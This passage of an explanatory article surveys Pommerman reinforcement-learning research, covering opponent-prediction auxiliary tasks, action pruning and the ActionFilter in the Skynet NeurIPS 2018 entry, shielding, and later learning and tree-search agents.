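The trick is good evidence that the auxiliary task worked. To block an opponent, the agent has to choose the cell the opponent is about to enter, which should be easier for a network that has learned to predict the opponent's next move. The paper gives no figure for how accurate the predictions were, so this behaviour is the most direct sign that they were any good.

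The result is much weaker evidence that the agents had become better at Pommerman, since the trick exploits a flaw in SimpleAgent and does not generalise to other opponents. The RBC Borealis post attributes the trick to agents from a preliminary experiment and mentions no opponent-prediction task. This suggests that agent modeling makes the trick easier to find but isn't necessary.

The trick also complicates the group's account of deceptive rewards, in which a win by the opponent's suicide takes no skill. The opponent still dies by its own bomb, but the agent has skilfully arranged it. The effect on learning is much the same, because the agent gets +1 without having to lay a bomb and escape from it.

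Hernandez-Leal and colleagues report no test against the Static opponent, where blocking gains nothing. Such a test would have settled much of this. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) guarded against the problem in its two-player Pommerman task by removing the opponent's ability to lay bombs, so that the opponent could not eliminate itself by accident.

None of the other agents in these experiments learned. SimpleAgent and both teammates behave partly at random, but they follow fixed rules. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues explain that such an agent is in effect part of the environment, so an ordinary learning algorithm can find the best response to it. An opponent that learned might stop walking into the block, and the network would have to keep revising its predictions. The researchers left learning opponents to future work.

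### When extra predictions help

Later research suggests that an auxiliary task helps most when the agent would otherwise learn poorly. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) trained agents on small problems that required tracking a hidden state. On the simple problems, even training the network to predict the true hidden state added almost nothing, because the agents had already learned to track it with Proximal Policy Optimization. The benefit grew on harder problems and with A2C, a close relative of A3C in which the workers update the network together. In *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025), Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues found that auxiliary tasks had only a small effect on agents trained in simulated movement and manipulation, but mattered more when each update used fewer samples.

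Plain A3C learns poorly in Pommerman, so the gains from terminal prediction are believable. A stronger algorithm might have gained much less from it.

According to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), auxiliary tasks help most when what the agent predicts is important for solving the problem and cannot be read from what it currently sees. An opponent's next move meets both conditions. A Pommerman agent also cannot see how many steps have been played, but knowing this is less clearly useful for winning.

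In *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026) derive a formula for the benefit of an auxiliary task in simple linear networks. The benefit depends on how closely the tasks are related and how noisy the labels are, which may explain why the running average worked better. The 2019 target is less relevant to survival than the 2018 target but much steadier. The 2018 target is very noisy because two games can pass through similar positions and end hundreds of steps apart. This explanation is only a guess, since the theory concerns prediction error rather than agents that explore.

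MR.Q, a strong general-purpose algorithm, uses a yes-or-no form of terminal prediction. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues introduced it in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Its network learns to predict the next state, the reward and whether the episode has just ended. Removing all three predictions reduced performance on each of four groups of benchmarks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (2026) applied MR.Q to steering a spacecraft and found that removing all three reduced the average return from about 10,500 to 3,000, while removing only the reward prediction or only the next-state prediction hardly changed it. Neither paper tested removing only the terminal prediction, so its own contribution is still unknown.

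Some evidence suggests that predicting what other agents will do helps in multi-agent problems. *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports an average improvement of 16% from its auxiliary tasks, with about 8% more training time. Predicting the other agents' motion helped more than predicting rewards, which largely repeated what the critic was already learning. However, *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that modeling an opponent only from its actions may be suboptimal, and several newer methods try to infer goals or intentions instead.

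An agent may also learn to model others without being told to. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents with memory to play a cooperative cooking game with many different partners. They gave the agents no auxiliary task, yet the agents' memory came to encode how fast each partner was at each job. It encoded much less of this when the agent could not decide which job the partner did. The blocking trick fits this pattern, since it is a way of controlling what the opponent does. But the Borealis agents had no memory of earlier steps, which may be one reason they benefited from an explicit task.

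*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2026) reports the most detailed test of opponent modeling. Two agents race to collect food on an 11 by 11 grid and can see only their surroundings. The learner was trained with and without a map of where its opponent is probably heading. After training, Petran and Edelkamp blanked out the map to see whether the agent used it while playing or had only benefited from it during training.

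The answer depended on how hard the training was. Where the plain agent trained well, the map added 0.3 to 0.6 pieces of food per game on the sparser grid against opponents that were also looking for food, and blanking out the map usually removed the whole advantage. The map added almost nothing when the opponent tracked the agent instead. Where the plain agent trained badly, part of the advantage remained after the map was blanked out, so the opponent model must also have made training more stable. Each setting had three runs, and the opponents followed fixed rules, as in the Borealis experiments.

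The same test would have been possible with AMF-A3C, whose opponent features feed directly into the policy. The blocking trick suggests that the Pommerman agents used their predictions during play, but without that test it is impossible to tell how much of their higher reward came from using the predictions and how much from steadier training.

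## What happens when deadly moves are simply removed?

An agent that imitates a planner or learns extra predictions can still blow itself up. In the group's most direct remedy, which Gao and colleagues call action pruning, a short program identifies the moves that lead to certain death and removes them before the network chooses a move. The method is not model-free, because the program needs the rules of the game, but it takes far less computation than a tree search.

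### How the pruning works

A bomb covers a cell if its flames will reach that cell. The safety value of a cell is the smallest number of steps from there to a cell that no bomb covers. For each of the six possible actions, the program does the following:

1. It works out where the agent would be after the action, and adds a bomb to the board if the action is to lay one.
2. It finds the safety value $n$ of that cell by searching outwards through cells the agent has not yet visited.
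3. It finds $m$, the number of steps before the first bomb covering the cell explodes.
4. It keeps the action only if $m > n$.

An agent four steps from safety may make a move if the bomb has six steps left, but not if it has three. The search also checks whether each cell on the route will be safe when the agent reaches it, so a path through flames doesn't count as an escape. In Gao and colleagues' corridor example, the rule allows only the step towards the exit.

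Gao and colleagues state that pruning never removes an optimal move if the agent sees the whole board and no bombs or opponents move. In a real game, an opponent can block the only escape route by walking or kicking a bomb into it, so a move the program kept can turn out to be deadly. In the team version, each agent also sees only four cells in every direction, and the program treats everything beyond that as wall. It may then remove a safe move because the escape route lies just out of view, and it can't account for bombs outside that view. RBC Borealis points out that a bomb with a long enough blast can kill an agent that never saw it.

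Gao and colleagues suggest handling moving opponents by searching all their possible moves. With three opponents, there are 216 combinations of moves at every step, so this would bring back much of the computation that pruning avoids.

### The full-board experiment

For this work, the group replaced A3C with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), another actor-critic algorithm, which limits how much the policy can change in one round of training. For each recorded move, the policy part of the loss is

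$$-\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)},\ 0.9,\ 1.1\right) A$$

The fraction is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that played the games, and $A$ is the advantage. The clip function keeps the fraction between 0.9 and 1.1. Once training has made a good action 10% more likely, raising its probability further doesn't lower the loss.

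The experiment used the full 11 by 11 board with Static opponents. In the free-for-all version, one learner had to kill three of them within 800 steps, and in the team version two learners had to kill two. The agents also received small rewards during the game, such as 0.01 for destroying a piece of wood and 0.5 for killing an opponent.

Gao and colleagues trained agents without pruning for 400,000 games over five days (5,000 iterations of 80 games), and the agents never won. With pruning, PPO learned both versions.

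They then tested the trained networks against SimpleAgent. In the free-for-all game, the network won 125 of 300 games against three SimpleAgents, or about 42%. A player as strong as SimpleAgent would win about a quarter. In the team game, the network won 70%. These are good results for networks trained only against opponents that stand still. However, the network still lost 45% of its free-for-all games, and the paper doesn't report how many of those deaths came from its own bombs. The group also tested only one trained network per version, so the results don't show how much performance would vary between training runs.

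### Skynet at NeurIPS 2018

An early version of the module went into Skynet, the group's entry in the Pommerman team competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2018. Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019), in *Skynet*, describe a team made of two copies of one network, each with a rule module called ActionFilter. The filter forbids an agent to:

- step onto a cell that will be in flames at the next step;
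- step onto a "doomed" cell, from which it could no longer escape;
- lay a bomb when its teammate is closer than the two agents' combined blast strength;
- lay a bomb while it stands within range of an earlier one.

The filter is cruder than the pruning algorithm. Neither bombing rule checks whether the agent can escape the bomb it is about to lay, and the filter treats moving bombs as stationary. Gao and colleagues' remark that bomb placing "becomes safe" with the filter is thus too strong. They acknowledge both simplifications and suggest that looking ahead with the escape rules would probably work better. But the filter is very fast, and a move took about 3 milliseconds, including the network's computation, against a limit of 100.

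Skynet trained first against a Static team and then against SmartRandomNoBomb, an agent that picks at random from the moves the filter allows and never lays a bomb. These opponents cannot kill themselves, so the network could not win through their mistakes or rely on the blocking trick. The network also earned small rewards for exploring and collecting power-ups, and 0.5 for each enemy's death. It eventually won about 70% of games against the Static team, but its win rate against SmartRandomNoBomb never reached 20%. Nearly all the remaining games were draws.

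Skynet came fifth of the 25 participants in the competition and second among the learning agents, behind Navocado, which came fourth overall. The top three all used tree search. Skynet was at a disadvantage because the outer walls closed in during competition games, and the group had trained it only on a version where the walls stay put.

In the group's own tests, Skynet won about 70% of games against a SimpleAgent team but only about 10% against a team of CautiousAgents, which are SimpleAgents modified to lay a bomb only when it is certain to kill an opponent. RBC Borealis reports that the group also entered CautiousAgent in the competition, where it finished seventh. The hand-written agent thus came within two places of the trained network, mostly by not taking risks with its own bombs.

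### Does the survival skill come from the filter?

That result lends some weight to an objection that students later raised in *Solving Pommerman with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their project used much of Skynet's code, but they found the strategy unsatisfying because it relies mainly on a fixed filter to stop the agents from bombing themselves. They report that people could consistently beat the agents after a couple of games. They also thought the filter made the agents too cautious, since two differently trained versions of Skynet usually tied when they played each other.

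Gao and colleagues wanted to tell the agent what not to do and let it discover the rest, so that training could focus on strategy. They never presented survival as something the network learned. They added that one could start training with the filter and remove it once the agent had some basic skills.

While the filter is on, the network can seldom take a deadly step, so it gets little evidence that such steps are bad. It may keep giving them a high probability, with no effect on its results until someone removes the filter. Neither Borealis paper on pruning reports a test in which the group trained an agent with the filter and then removed it.

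Another group came closer. Meisheri, Shelke and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating Training in Pommerman with Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, worked at TCS Research in India. They first trained a network to copy SimpleAgent's moves from 50,000 games, then improved it with PPO over another 100,000. Their filter was simpler than Skynet's. If the network chose a move into flames, or into the range of a bomb about to explode, the program replaced it with a random move in another direction. They then played 1,000 games in each of several settings with the filter on and off. Against SimpleAgent, the results were:

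| Training | Filter during the test | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Off | 33% | 42% | 25% |
| Imitation only | On | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Imitation, then PPO | Off | 35% | 38% | 27% |
| Imitation, then PPO | On | 62% | 8% | 30% |

Switching on the filter added 27 percentage points to either network's win rate, while the 100,000 games of PPO added two. The objection that most of the strength came from the rules is therefore right for this agent and this opponent.

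Games against a Static team give even clearer evidence about safety, because Static opponents lay no bombs and a team can lose only if its own bombs kill both its members. The PPO-trained team lost 13.8% of these games without the filter and 0.3% with it. This is the closest the Pommerman papers come to directly counting the deaths a filter prevents. The network had still not learned to do without the filter, although it had played most of its training games without one.

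The experiment by Meisheri and colleagues is limited evidence about Skynet because they used the filter in only 30% of their training games. PPO assumes that the recorded moves came from the policy, and replacing too many of them made training unstable. Pruning as the Borealis group described it removes moves before the network chooses, and the network learns a policy over those that remain. An agent that always trains this way might depend on the filter even more. On the other hand, Meisheri and colleagues switched the filter off only for the test. Further training without it might have let the network learn the missing skill.

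The student project also contains some evidence that training matters. The students kept Skynet's reward structure but trained a new network on their own sequence of lessons. This agent, Skynet6407, performed better than the competition version and finished its games faster. If the filter alone explained Skynet's performance, changing the lessons should have made little difference.

### Shielding

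Researchers in safe reinforcement learning usually call this kind of protection shielding. A shield in the strict sense uses a written safety requirement and a model of how actions change the environment. It allows an action only if the agent can still meet the requirement afterwards, whatever the other players do and whatever happens by chance. Some shields remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses, as in the Borealis group's work, while others correct the agent's choice afterwards, as in the work of Meisheri and colleagues.

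By that standard, ActionFilter is a partial shield. It protects the agent from the first training game onwards, which imitation and auxiliary tasks cannot do, but only against dangers it can detect while treating the board as motionless. A full shield for Pommerman would have to assume that opponents will block every exit they can reach, which could rule out so many bombs that the agent would hardly be able to play. It would also need a reliable model of the game. Pommerman's rules provide one, but nobody has such a model for many settings where accidents matter more.

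### Stronger agents since Skynet

The tree-search agents that beat Skynet also use the rules of the game, but they plan with them at every move instead of only removing the worst options. Weil and colleagues attribute the 2018 winner's success to searching more than ten steps ahead, far enough to include the explosion of a newly placed bomb. The method comes from *Real-time tree search with pessimistic scenarios*, by Osogami and Takahashi of IBM. Their program searches all branches to a fixed depth, then follows a single pessimistic scenario. Because that scenario has no branches, the program can follow it far into the future within the time limit. The runner-up searched only about two steps deep on average, and an extended version of it won the 2019 competition.

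The strongest learning agent published since then appears to be the one in *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman* (Huynh, Cao and Wu, 2024). It beat Skynet in 96% of games and Navocado in 88%. It won 30% of games against dypm, the tree-search program that came third in 2018, and between 2% and 9% against five other agents that search or communicate with their teammates. So planners were still well ahead of learners six years after the competition.

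Huynh and colleagues describe no action filter. They got past the early suicides by changing the reward at each step to

$$r = \alpha\, e + (1-\alpha)\,R, \qquad \alpha = 1 - \tanh(1.2\,x)$$

Here $e$ is a reward for exploring, including 0.005 for laying a bomb and 0.1 for picking up a power-up. $R$ is the game's own reward, including −1 for dying, and $x$ is the average number of enemies the agent kills per game. At the start $x$ is 0 and $\alpha$ is 1, so the agent is rewarded for every bomb it lays and isn't penalized for blowing itself up. By the time it kills an average of one enemy per game, $\alpha$ has fallen to about 0.17 and the agent receives most of the penalty for dying. After about 5 million steps, the agent was winning 55% of games against a Static team. It then trained against opponents that moved and laid bombs, and finally against a population of other agents for 200 million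 steps.

PPO can learn on the full board without pruning if the designers stop punishing suicide for a while, which weakens the Borealis group's case that pruning is needed. But this method lets the agent die any number of times during early training. That is fine in a game but would be wrong for a robot, so pruning would keep its advantage there.

No stronger Pommerman player seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *CATArena* (2025), a benchmark for programs written by language models, had models including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro code Pommerman players. Almost all the players failed. Some wandered about without laying bombs, some laid bombs and didn't get away, and others stood still. The first two failures closely resemble those of the early learning agents, although the language models' programs had not learned from any games. The models wrote between 100 and 400 lines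 of code, while a competent human solution takes about 1,000. These models date from 2025, so the result is a poor guide to what newer ones could do.

### People as a source of guidance

ActionFilter is a form of human advice. People who understood the game wrote down once the rules for what an agent should never do, and the program applied them millions of times with almost no further effort. Blocking dangerous moves by hand would take far more work. Even at ten seconds a game, a person would need more than 1,100 hours to watch the 400,000 games that the group ran without pruning.

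Demonstrations need less constant attention. In PI-A3C, a person could replace the planner. A person would be slower but could supply a sense of strategy that 75 random rollouts and a list of forbidden moves both lack. The students reached a similar view by the end of their project. They advised others to begin by imitating a decent player, human or program, and wished they had done so themselves.

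Taylor has since made human guidance a main subject of his research, and studies how people can advise agents as they learn.
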